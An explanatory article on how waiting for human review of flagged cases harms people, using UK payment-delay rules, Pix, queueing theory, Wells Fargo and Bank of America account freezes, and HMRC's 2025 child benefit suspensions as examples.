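# Waiting for human review as a harm to the people affected

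## What it means to wait for human review

In human review, a person decides a single case that an automated system or a first check has flagged. Banks use it for suspicious payments, tax and benefit offices for doubtful claims, health insurers for treatments that need approval, and social media companies for posts that may break their rules. Software handles most cases in seconds and flags the ones that look suspicious or uncertain. Passing a flagged case to a person, instead of letting the automated decision stand, is called deferral.

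The interim treatment is what happens to a payment, claimant or post between the flag and the human decision. It takes two basic forms. Hold first means freezing, stopping, blocking or detaining until a person has decided. Release first means letting the payment, person or post go on in the meantime. The American bank Wells Fargo held first when it froze accounts, as did the British tax authority HMRC when it suspended child benefit. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released first when it left some flagged posts online while they waited for its reviewers. In all three cases, a provisional decision was in force long before a reviewer opened the file.

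### One flagged payment

Suppose a customer of a British bank orders a £3,000 transfer on a Monday morning, as a deposit for a builder she has never paid before. The bank's fraud software flags it because the payee is new and the sum is larger than her usual payments. A memorandum on delayed payments from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, gives the end of the next business day as the normal limit for a transfer to arrive, so without the flag the money would have to reach the builder's bank by the end of Tuesday.

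The flag alone does not entitle the bank to hold back the money. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) require "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, places that standard somewhere between speculation and knowledge in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). An unusual payment is only a reason to enquire, since even customers with steady habits sometimes make one.

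If the bank does find grounds, it may delay the payment while it contacts the customer, the builder's bank or the police, but only until the end of the fourth business day, here Friday. The £3,000 stays in her account and earns interest, but she cannot spend it. By the end of Tuesday the bank must tell her that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her. Once it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must send it, and the FCA rules out a policy of just waiting until the four days are up. The regulations don't require a person to make the decision, but the delay is meant to allow a conversation, and the FCA thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time.

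On Monday the bank does not know whether the builder is genuine. If he is, he may have given her slot to somebody else by Friday, but if he is a fraudster, the delay has saved her £3,000. The wait can also affect people who never dealt with the bank. Firms that answered the FCA's consultation described a merchant who mistakes a delayed payment for a cancelled one, withholds the goods, and then receives the money days later.

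Brazil has a much shorter hold. Its central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that settles transfers in seconds, after which the paying bank cannot reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes and simulates the rules. A bank may hold a suspicious outgoing transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and if no analyst has decided by then, the transfer settles. Pix is therefore hold first until the time runs out, then release first. In one case from the central bank's training material, the accounts that had received five victims' money forwarded it within two to four minutes, and 863,000 reais went through four hops in under five hours. In 2025, the official recovery procedure returned 9% of the value in accepted fraud reports.

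### Who pays for the wait

Who is harmed by waiting depends on how the case is treated in the meantime, and how much they are harmed depends on the truth about the case, which nobody knows yet. Together, these two factors give four outcomes.

| | Hold first | Release first |
|---|---|---|
| The case is legitimate | An innocent person goes without money, treatment or liberty, and the harm grows with each day | No harm from the wait; the reviewer spends time on a case that needed none |
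| The case is not legitimate | The hold prevents the harm, and a longer wait costs the public little | Victims and the public bear the harm, which may arrive at once or grow daily |

A flagged case that turns out to be legitimate is a false positive. Where wrongdoing is rare, even good software flags more legitimate cases than real wrongdoing. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, banks accept fraud reports on 0.0056% of Pix transfers, or 56 in a million. Software that caught all 56 and wrongly flagged only one legitimate transfer in a thousand would flag about 1,056 transfers per million, about 1,000 of them legitimate. Some fraud goes unreported, so the true ratio is probably a little less lopsided. Under hold first, nearly all the waiting would fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

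If banks release payments before human review, people avoid the wait, but victims and banks bear the losses from any fraud that review would have stopped. UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. Of this, £576.4 million was lost in 248,070 cases where the account holder was tricked into sending the money, or roughly £2,300 a case. These sums include payments that no system flagged, so human review could have stopped only part of the fraud. Banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules in their first year, but reimbursement doesn't stop the money from reaching criminals.

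These rules give a British bank a reason to prefer holding payments. It may have to refund the customer if it releases a scam payment, but if it holds a genuine one, it owes her only the interest and charges that the delay caused. The FCA tells firms to keep the effect on legitimate payments small, and to record how long each delay lasted and whether the payment eventually went through. This supervision doesn't require the bank to compensate the customer for the days she lost.

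The harm from each extra day of waiting also follows different patterns in different cases. Most of the damage from a released scam payment comes within hours, and by the third day there may be nothing left to save. A benefit paid to someone who is not entitled to it costs the public the same amount every week. A harmful post does its damage as people see it, so a post from a popular account may do most of its damage on the first day. A held wage may cause no harm for a week and then lead to a missed rent payment on the first of the month. The average wait is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one knows which of these patterns applies.

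### Harm that can be repaid and harm that cannot

Some of the harm from waiting is only financial and can be repaid. The British regulations make the bank liable for interest and charges that result from a delay, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. The FCA adds that this includes late fees charged by third parties. If a customer's credit card payment arrives late because her bank held it, the bank must refund the card company's late fee.

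The bank is not liable for lost opportunities, such as the FCA's example of an investment that a customer could not make in time. A court could put a figure on her loss, but she goes uncompensated because the rule is narrow. The industry had asked the regulator to make the rule's limits clearer.

Other harm cannot be repaired afterwards. A family that lost its home while a benefit office checked its claim does not get the home back when the arrears are paid. A worker who lost a job in detention may not get it back on release. Under release first, taking down an intimate image on the fifth day does not undo five days of viewing. Repairable harm can also become permanent as the wait goes on. A missed rent payment brings a fee in the first week and can lead to eviction some months later, so a delay that full back payment would repair for someone with savings can do permanent damage to someone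 without them.

### Why queues grow so suddenly

How long people wait depends on how many cases arrive and on the review capacity, the number of cases that the reviewers can decide in a given time. Two results from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, are enough to make sense of most backlog figures. The first is Little's law, after the American operations researcher John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

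cases waiting = arrivals per day × average wait in days

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. Dividing 150 by 50 gives her correspondents' average wait, three days, so nobody has to time the messages. The same calculation works for any office that publishes its backlog and intake. If an office has 6,000 open files and receives 200 new ones a day, the average wait is 30 days.

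As Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, a case in the queue adds to the length of the queue and to the total waiting time at the same moment. Dividing the total days that all cases spent waiting by the number of days in the period gives the average queue, and dividing the same total by the number of cases gives the average wait. Little's law therefore holds exactly over any finite period and for any order of service. An office that takes urgent cases first changes who waits, but it does not change the average wait unless the urgent cases are also quicker to decide.

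Little's law links the queue to the wait but does not predict either. For that, the simplest queue formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Take a team that can decide 100 cases a day.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Cases in the system on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 day | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 day | 19 |
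| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

When a team can review 100 cases a day, an increase from 90 to 99 arrivals a day raises the workload by a tenth but makes the average wait for a decision ten times as long. Cases arrive in bunches, and the team needs spare capacity to clear them. Its spare capacity falls from a tenth to a hundredth, so each bunch takes longer to clear and the next one adds to it. The team can't save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cuts the average wait from a full day to about a tenth of a day.

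Above 100 arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. With 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by ten cases daily. After 30 days, 300 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits three days. The queue averaged 150 cases over the month, so by Little's law the average wait was about 1.4 days (150 divided by 110). That figure is accurate, but someone who applies at the end of the month will wait about twice as long. If arrivals then fall back to 90 a day, the team needs another month to clear the backlog.

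The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times also vary at random, and that all cases join one queue served by a single fast reviewer. Real offices often don't meet these assumptions. For ten people who each decide ten cases a day, the average time at 90 arrivals a day is about 0.17 day instead of the 0.1 the formula gives, although at 99 arrivals the two figures are nearly the same. The time increases more if the queue is split. If each of the ten people has a separate queue with nine arrivals a day, the average time is 1/(10 − 9), or a full day, with the same staff and workload. Automated flags can also arrive all at once, as when an office runs a data match over every claimant in one night, and then the wait is longer than the formula predicts.

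The timing of staff hours matters as well as the number of staff. In the Pix simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, one fixed flagging rule sent analysts more alerts than they could handle at busy times, and 52% of alerts expired with no decision. When the simulated bank rescheduled the same total working hours to match when alerts came in, 2% expired. Some of the simulator's inputs are assumptions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

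### Is a slow decision the safe one?

If waiting for human review does harm, the argument goes, that harm should be counted when comparing review with a fast automated decision that is sometimes wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a formal model, where each waiting case adds a holding cost in every period. The penalty for sending one more case to a person therefore depends on how long the queue already is, whereas standard models of deferral fix it in advance. The model also assumes that the human expert is always right, which favors human review, and that a day of waiting does the same harm in every case, which ignores the difference between a customer who loses some interest and a tenant who loses a home.

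The opposing view is that a slow, careful decision is the safe default, because an error may be irreversible and a delay is usually an inconvenience. Banks and many of their customers hold a similar view. MoneyWeek's *Banks given additional 72 hours to investigate suspicious payments* quotes Ben Donaldson of UK Finance, who argued that the extra time lets firms reach customers and help them resist coercion by criminals. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* reports an October 2025 survey of 5,000 consumers by the research firm Javelin. A fifth had had a card payment declined over suspected fraud in the past year, and 70% of those thought such declines necessary. This supports some friction, but a customer whose card is declined can often confirm the purchase or pay another way, so the survey is weak evidence of how people feel after a week without their wages.

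Donaldson's argument is stronger than the survey, because in a scam the delay itself can help the victim. Firms told the FCA that some victims trust the fraudster so completely that they will send the payment through another bank if their own refuses it. Persuading such a person that it is a scam takes time, and the bank can use each day of the hold to try.

Most of the wait for human review is time in a queue, when nobody is looking at the case. In the example with 99 arrivals a day, the average case is in the system for a full day but with the reviewer for only a hundredth of a day. The time in the queue delays the decision without making it more careful.

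## Frozen accounts at Wells Fargo and limits on held payments

From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo usually froze a customer's whole account when it suspected that a deposit was fraudulent. More than a million customers lost access to their money, on average for at least two weeks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law against banks, settled the matter in December 2022 with a *Consent Order* that also covers car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

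### How one deposit froze everything

An automated fraud detection system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. The bank relied largely on this system when it froze the account that had received the deposit and the customer's other accounts. Someone who deposited one doubtful check could therefore lose the use of unrelated wages and savings. The freeze lasted until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money, so these customers also had to move their wages and bills to another account.

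In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" and did not mention the employees, whose role makes this a case of human review as well as of bad software. The CFPB did not say how many of the deposits were legitimate, or how much of the two weeks the files spent in a queue. Without those figures, it is unclear whether more reviewers would have shortened the freezes.

One million freezes over the roughly 2,130 days from January 2011 to October 2016 is about 470 a day. If each freeze lasted 14 days, Little's law gives a rough estimate of 6,600 customers without access to their money at any one time. Unless the practice began long before 2011, the true figure was probably higher, because the CFPB's numbers are minimums.

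Wells Fargo agreed to pay these customers more than $160 million, with a minimum of $150 each. For a two-week freeze, the minimum comes to about $11 a day, whether the customer missed a rent payment or barely noticed. For a wrongly repossessed car, the same order sets $4,000 for transport and other expenses, on top of the costs of the repossession. The order came six years after the practice ended, too late to help customers pay bills that were due during a freeze.

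### Holding the deposit instead of the account

Under US law, a bank's practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The CFPB concluded that the freezes met all three conditions. Its case summary, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022), adds that the bank froze accounts "when lesser restraints were available". Stopping fraud is a benefit, but if a smaller hold would stop the same fraud, freezing the whole account adds harm without preventing more fraud.

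Suppose a customer has $2,400 in her account and pays in a $600 check that the system flags.

| | Hold on the $600 check | Freeze on the whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Money she can use | $2,400 | Nothing |
| The bank's loss if the check is counterfeit | None | None |
| If a thief has taken over the account | The thief can still take $2,400 | The thief can take nothing |

The freeze adds protection only in the last row. A bank has reason to hold the $2,400 if it suspects a stolen login, but not if it suspects only a bad check.

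The CFPB's order requires Wells Fargo, when it suspects a deposit, to hold only that item, or use some other restraint short of a full freeze, if this is reasonable in the circumstances and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank may still block all withdrawals, or all activity, when that is reasonable and appropriate. The CFPB set no deadline for the employee's decision, so the order does not limit how long a customer may wait for the rest of the money in the account.

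By then, Wells Fargo had switched to holds on individual deposited items under Regulation CC, the federal rule on how soon customers can spend what they deposit. *An Overview of the Reasonable Cause to Doubt Collectibility Exception*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, explains that the rule's exceptions allow longer holds on riskier deposits, for example because of a check's size or the customer's history, but not on cash or electronic payments. The exceptions therefore don't cover wages that arrive electronically.

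Holds on individual deposits can still hurt people with little money. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a customer whose balance was negative on six or more banking days in six months loses the normal timetable for accessing deposited checks for the next six months. Someone who regularly runs out of money before payday is also more likely to need the check at once.

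The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, issued that July, concerns freezes with no employee involved. The bank issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. When cardholders reported missing money, employees investigated, for instance by checking cash machine footage, until reports surged in the summer of 2020. From September 28, the bank ran the reports through a filter instead. It rejected any report that matched one of three indicators and, for most of the following months, froze the account. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding real fraud would need a detailed review of accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021, it had rejected about 188,000 reports on the filter's result alone. Some cardholders went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.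 The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and barred it from freezing these cards, or rejecting reports, solely on a filter's result. It also required the bank to compensate cardholders for the financial harm caused while their accounts were frozen, with an individual review for people who could prove larger losses. That fits the harm better than Wells Fargo's flat minimum, although it puts the burden of proof on the customer.

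### The British limit on a held payment

In Britain, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can delay a single outgoing payment, such as the £3,000 for a builder, until the end of the fourth business day at most. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) still contains this limit in the version up to date to August 9, 2026.

They cover only payments in sterling within the United Kingdom that the payer authorized and the payee did not initiate. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out. A bank that suspects the payer cannot use this power and must turn to the separate law on money laundering. When firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found no further evidence, it replied that a delay does not change the conditions for refusing a payment. A bank that refuses a delayed payment must give notice by the end of the fourth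 business day.

Incoming payments, such as wages, have weaker protection because they lack the four-day limit that applies to outgoing payments. A bank must normally make incoming money available at once, but the FCA does not consider it liable for a delay if releasing the money would break money laundering or terrorist financing law, or if its responsible officer cannot yet tell whether it would for reasons outside the bank's control. The officer should act "as quickly as practicable", with no fixed number of days. The FCA says the payment should count from the day it arrived.

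HM Treasury made the bank liable for interest and charges, which moves part of the cost of waiting from the customer to the bank. The amounts are usually small. If the customer owed 20% annual interest on the £3,000, three extra days would cost the bank about £5, plus any late fee. Such a small amount gives the bank little reason to decide faster, so the deadline probably helps the customer more than the liability does.

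### Provisional credit in the United States

The American rule on disputed payments shifts much more of the burden of waiting from the customer to the bank. The rule, part of the federal Regulation E on electronic transfers, applies when a customer reports an error such as a withdrawal she did not authorize. As the CFPB set out in the Bank of America order, the bank has ten business days to investigate and report the result. It can take up to 45 calendar days, but only if it credits the disputed amount to her account within those ten business days. The limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, for transfers initiated outside a US state, and for transfers within 30 days of an account's first deposit. A cash machine withdrawal does not qualify for the 90 days just because it took place in a shop.

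If a customer finds $900 missing and the bank needs 45 days to investigate, the rule shortens her wait for the money from 45 days to about 14 at most, and the bank covers the $900 for the other 31. America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* notes that customers get "full use of the funds" in the meantime. If the bank confirms the error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds no error, it can take the credit back, at the risk that she has already spent the money.

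If an investigation lasts more than ten business days, the bank must provisionally credit the customer, so each further day of waiting costs the bank money. Banks can avoid that cost by hiring more reviewers or by rejecting reports faster. Bank of America's filter sped up rejections, and once the bank had rejected a report, it no longer had an open investigation that required provisional credit. US law requires a reasonable investigation, and the CFPB found that a filter alone was not one. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian reports that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

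Banks without such a filter also miss the deadline. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, examiners have found institutions that take longer than ten business days to investigate without giving provisional credit, or that give the credit late or without the interest due. Consumer Compliance Outlook also describes demands that slow an investigation, such as requiring a notarized affidavit, a police report or that the customer first try to settle with the merchant. For new accounts the limit is 20 business days, which can leave customers without the money for about four weeks.

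Provisional credit would not have helped the Wells Fargo customers, because a frozen balance is not an error under Regulation E. A similar rule for frozen accounts would require a bank either to decide within a fixed time or to let the customer spend some of the money at the bank's risk. Banks could fairly object that a real fraudster would empty the account on the first day of access. That objection is strong for the suspect deposit but much weaker for wages that arrived before it, so a rule could start with money that nobody disputes.

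### When the delay protects the customer

The Treasury minister who announced the British rule in March 2024 also argued that a delay can help a scam victim. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* quotes him as hoping that banks could "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". The FCA revised its guidance accordingly and made clear that a bank may use the delay to talk the customer out of paying by another route. On this view, a customer who is angry about a delay may be grateful for it a few days later, so it would be a mistake to count her wait only as harm.

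The argument is plausible, but the official evidence is thin. The FCA gave no figures for it in its November 2024 guidance. It planned to collect data from firms through its ordinary supervision and to consult later on permanent monitoring. Some respondents had asked for data on how many delays hit real scams and how many hit legitimate payments, which are needed to judge the policy. UK Finance's fraud losses for 2025 can't settle the question either, because they don't show what would have happened without the delays.

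If a delay does £10 of harm to the average payer that nobody refunds, the policy roughly breaks even when it stops one average scam of £2,300 in every 230 delayed payments. At £100 of harm, it has to stop one in 23. Banks may well do better than that, because they need reasonable grounds for each delay. But a scam doesn't count as stopped if the victim pays through another bank the next day. The average also doesn't show that a late payment is a disaster for a few people, such as a buyer who loses a house.

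The benefit depends on the bank using the time to talk to the customer. Bank of America communicated little with its cardholders in California. Its rejection letters did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 a separate letter did, but it came several days after the freeze had begun, and some cardholders received no notice. Cardholders spent hours a day on the phone, and some agents wrongly told them that the state had frozen their accounts. To get access again, most had to prove their identity to California's benefit office, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The exceptions were people whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a legislator, a lawyer or the press. In March 2021 the bank switched to a block that cardholders could lift by proving their identity to the bank instead of the state.

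Protecting customers from scams is also a poor justification for Wells Fargo's freezes. When a scammer tricks someone into depositing a counterfeit check and passing on part of the money, a hold on the check keeps the bank from paying out money against it. A full freeze gives more protection if the victim is about to send the scammer her own savings, but a bank with reason to fear that could delay that one payment.

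### What American banks may tell customers in 2026

Wells Fargo no longer has to follow the 2022 order. PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reports the bank's announcement that the order has ended. Under its terms, the order would have expired by December 20, 2025. The general ban on unfair practices still applies, but the bank no longer has a specific duty to prefer a hold on one item.

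American banks have often worried that explaining a freeze could break the law. When they suspect a crime, they file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, and they are not allowed to reveal that the report exists. The secrecy protects investigations and the people who file reports. In a 2025 consultation on payment fraud, commenters asked regulators how banks could keep these reports secret and still tell customers promptly what was happening.

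On September 2, 2026, four banking regulators and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). It confirms that banks may discuss the underlying facts of a suspicious transaction, including its date, amount and parties. They may also tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may be related to suspected fraud, and ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. Banks may do this even if a well-informed customer could guess from the facts that the bank had filed a report. These conversations can shorten a wait, because a customer who knows what the bank suspects can send the document that clears it up.

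The agencies added no new legal duty or supervisory expectation, so a bank can still say nothing. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory. Britain already requires banks to give reasons for delaying a payment, unless giving them would be unlawful. For closures of open-ended contracts made from April 28, 2026, firms there must also give 90 days' notice and sufficiently specific reasons (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). The closure rules do not help a customer whose bank freezes her account but keeps it open.

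## HMRC's suspension of child benefit in 2025

Between August and October 2025, the British tax authority HMRC stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because airline records suggested they had moved abroad. It asked them to prove they still lived in the United Kingdom, and by April 2026 it had accepted that 59% of the families were entitled to the money. The main source on the case is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament.

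HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 the rate is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. The claimant must live in the UK, with some exceptions, such as government staff posted overseas. After a parent claims for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to fraud and error in child benefit in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, and claimants who had moved abroad were one of the most common causes.

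### From an airline record to a stopped payment

The first full rollout in 2025 worked as follows:

1. HMRC sent claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removed a few of these, such as people who had died or no longer received the benefit.
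4. For the rest, it opened an enquiry, stopped the payments at once and sent a letter that asked for evidence of UK residence within a month.
5. Staff read the reply and either reinstated the payments, asked for more evidence or ended the claim. If no reply came, HMRC ended the claim. The claimant could then ask it to reconsider.

The flag was weak evidence that someone had emigrated. Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The match covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated, as did someone who flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin and over the land border. HMRC knew of these limits, and the Home Office had advised that the data was not enough on its own to establish where someone lived. The results were especially poor in Northern Ireland. HMRC's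 chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible.

HMRC told the NAO that staff following guidance, rather than automated systems, made each decision to open an enquiry, stop payments or end a claim. Staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of October 20. HMRC considered the temporary staff on the project too inexperienced to judge employment records, so staff approved each suspension without the evidence that would have cleared thousands of the families. The human review that could help a family came later, when someone read its reply.

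### What HMRC changed after the pilot

HMRC had tested the method on 3,656 enquiries between March and December 2024. It stopped payments immediately in the pilot too, but experienced staff first looked up each claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct tax from wages. If the records showed a continuing job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and the family never heard about it.

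HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people who had worked on tax credits, an older benefit, and knew how to do these checks. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes some judgment, because a payment may be a pension or come from an international employer. HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension and the family's reply.

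HMRC also lengthened the form, because the pilot had shown that it needed more information about people who may keep their benefit under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's exit from the European Union. It sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area, including British citizens back from a holiday. HMRC did not test the letter first, and it believes most of the families received it.

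The families also had to supply bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a medical record, some of which depend on other busy offices. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a father in Devon said his two-year-old had been healthy since January and so had no recent appointment to show. HMRC had stopped his payments after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. It told him that reinstatement could take up to ten weeks from the day it received his documents.

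The travel records now went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period brought in old trips and even families whose child was born after the supposed absence. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* describes a woman who received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal in October 2023 that she never took because she was in hospital. A 12-month limit would have excluded that booking.

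Staff agreed the changes to the check and the form at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the project and that nobody had formally assessed the risks. HMRC had expected the check to catch some eligible families, but foresaw only a "small additional administrational burden" for them, a description that omits the weeks without money.

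### A cheap check on the wrong side of the queue

HMRC brought back a simpler version of the employment check at the end of October 2025 and trained the new staff to do it. By mid-November, the check had led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically, which was 22% of all suspended claims and 38% of those HMRC had cleared by April 2026. More than a third of the families who wrongly lost their payments could therefore have kept them if HMRC had checked its own records first. The new check was less thorough than the pilot's and favored claimants, so it may have cleared some people who had left the UK.

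Skipping the check also delayed everyone else. The NAO's weekly counts imply that HMRC opened about 13,900 enquiries in the three weeks from October 6 and closed about 760. Families had a month to reply, which explains part of the gap. But by October 26 HMRC had closed only about 1,660 enquiries in total, although it had opened more than 3,400 over a month earlier. Each family with an obvious UK job added to that queue, and many also rang the helpline.

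The queue then shrank quickly, as HMRC closed about 2,500 enquiries in the week of October 27 and about 5,000 the week after. It had set up a dedicated team for calls and stopped opening new cases, but most of the increase in speed probably came from easier tests. Besides the employment check, HMRC began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

The employment check cannot clear everyone, because PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed or people without a job. The Detail reported that HMRC told one parent, a self-employed university lecturer on the Isle of Wight, that she had left the country in March 2024, based on a work trip to Mexico for which she never checked in. Even a perfect PAYE check would have left her in the queue. More of the families who remain after such a check will have irregular incomes, and they may be less able to manage without the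 benefit for a month or two.

### How long the families waited

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible and 38% as ineligible, with 3% still open. The National Audit Office refers in its press summary to "over 8000" genuine claimants, which appears to leave out those cleared by the employment check. HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The remaining 7%, about 1,000 families, were still waiting at New Year, at least two months after their payments had stopped.

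These dates don't show how long a typical family waited, since payments stopped at different times between August and late October. When the NAO asked how long reinstatement took on average, HMRC said that it had no data on this and that cases open and close on a rolling basis. During the rollout it had tracked eligible and ineligible claims, losses prevented and calls. The FCA, by contrast, tells British banks to record how long they delay each suspicious payment.

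Little's law gives a rough estimate of how long enquiries stayed active, without the dates of individual enquiries. The NAO published the number of active enquiries for each of the 15 weeks up to the week of November 3. These add up to about 110,600 enquiry-weeks across about 24,200 enquiries, an average of roughly 4.6 weeks each.

The true average was longer, because 15,015 enquiries were still open in the last of those weeks and the sum leaves out the rest of their wait. Some smaller errors inflate the estimate. A weekly count treats an enquiry that began on a Friday as open for the whole week, and about 370 of the enquiries, opened at the end of October, did not stop any payments. The estimate also mixes eligible and ineligible families, and the money may not have arrived on the day HMRC closed a case.

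Marks's monthly figures allow an estimate of how long eligible families waited. HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible by late July 2026. Of these, about 11,900 were still waiting at the end of October, 3,600 at the end of November and 1,600 at the end of December. Their waits after October add up to about 61,000 weeks, or a little over four weeks per family. The average enquiry had been open for about four weeks by the end of October, so eligible families waited about eight weeks in total on average. If the November figure dates from the middle of the month, as the NAO's 76% suggests, the average was closer to seven. Eight weeks of child benefit for one child at the 2026-27 rate comes to £216.

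HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated. It also offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. Those 51 were roughly one in 280 of the families it had cleared. HMRC pointed out to the NAO that both compensation and complaints had stayed low. Neither is good evidence of how families fared, because HMRC mostly pays compensation to people who complain, and many families may have been content to get their money back. Complaints about child benefit did not rise in the autumn of 2025, even though weekly calls from the affected families rose from 132 in mid-September to 3,205 at the end of October. HMRC would have had little warning without those calls, the press reports and the letters from members of Parliament.

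### HMRC's reasons for stopping the money first

HMRC has a duty to stop paying people who are not entitled, and the NAO had qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts because of the level of fraud and error in child benefit. The law lets HMRC suspend payments when someone's eligibility is in question. HMRC found the claim ineligible in 61% of the pilot's enquiries, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for immediate suspension. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that a full program would save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government normally expects.

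The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes an internal report that HMRC sent to the Cabinet Office in November 2025. In it, officials argued that stopping the money protected public funds and also prompted claimants to make contact. The pilot offers some support for the worry that claimants would not otherwise respond, since HMRC had at first invited them to phone interviews and gave up because few attended.

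The NAO did not object to the use of travel data and urged HMRC to keep trying new methods. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee praised the idea but called the first rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

The percentages are only a rough guide to how many of the suspensions were right. HMRC counts claimants who never reply as ineligible, though some may be eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on the form. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of HMRC's findings of ineligibility on appeal. Conversely, the NAO thinks that confirmation by phone probably made the check easier to pass, so some of the claimants HMRC cleared may have been living abroad.

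The share of claims found ineligible also depended heavily on when it was measured. Among closed cases, it was 8% at the end of November and 41% at the end of February, according to Marks's figures. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, while HMRC did not close most of the ineligible claims until January and February. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that at least 71% of the suspensions had been wrong, and in March he revised this to about 60%. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer reverses the first assessment, is therefore unreliable while many cases are still waiting.

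### Asking before stopping the money

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 and now looks at PAYE records before it contacts anyone. It leaves out people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and the Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the data match. Families get a letter with 15 questions and have a month to reply, while their payments continue. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides.

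The extra month costs money because HMRC keeps paying families who have left the UK. For a family with one child, that is about £117 at the 2026-27 rate. The table shows the effect of another month of payment per 100 enquiries, for the mix of cases in the first rollout, in the pilot and among the Northern Irish claimants.

| | Ineligible families | Paid to them in the extra month | Eligible families | Income they keep that month |
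|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout | 38 | £4,450 | 59 | £6,920 |
| Pilot | 61 | £7,150 | 39 | £4,570 |
| Northern Ireland | 10 | £1,170 | 90 | £10,550 |

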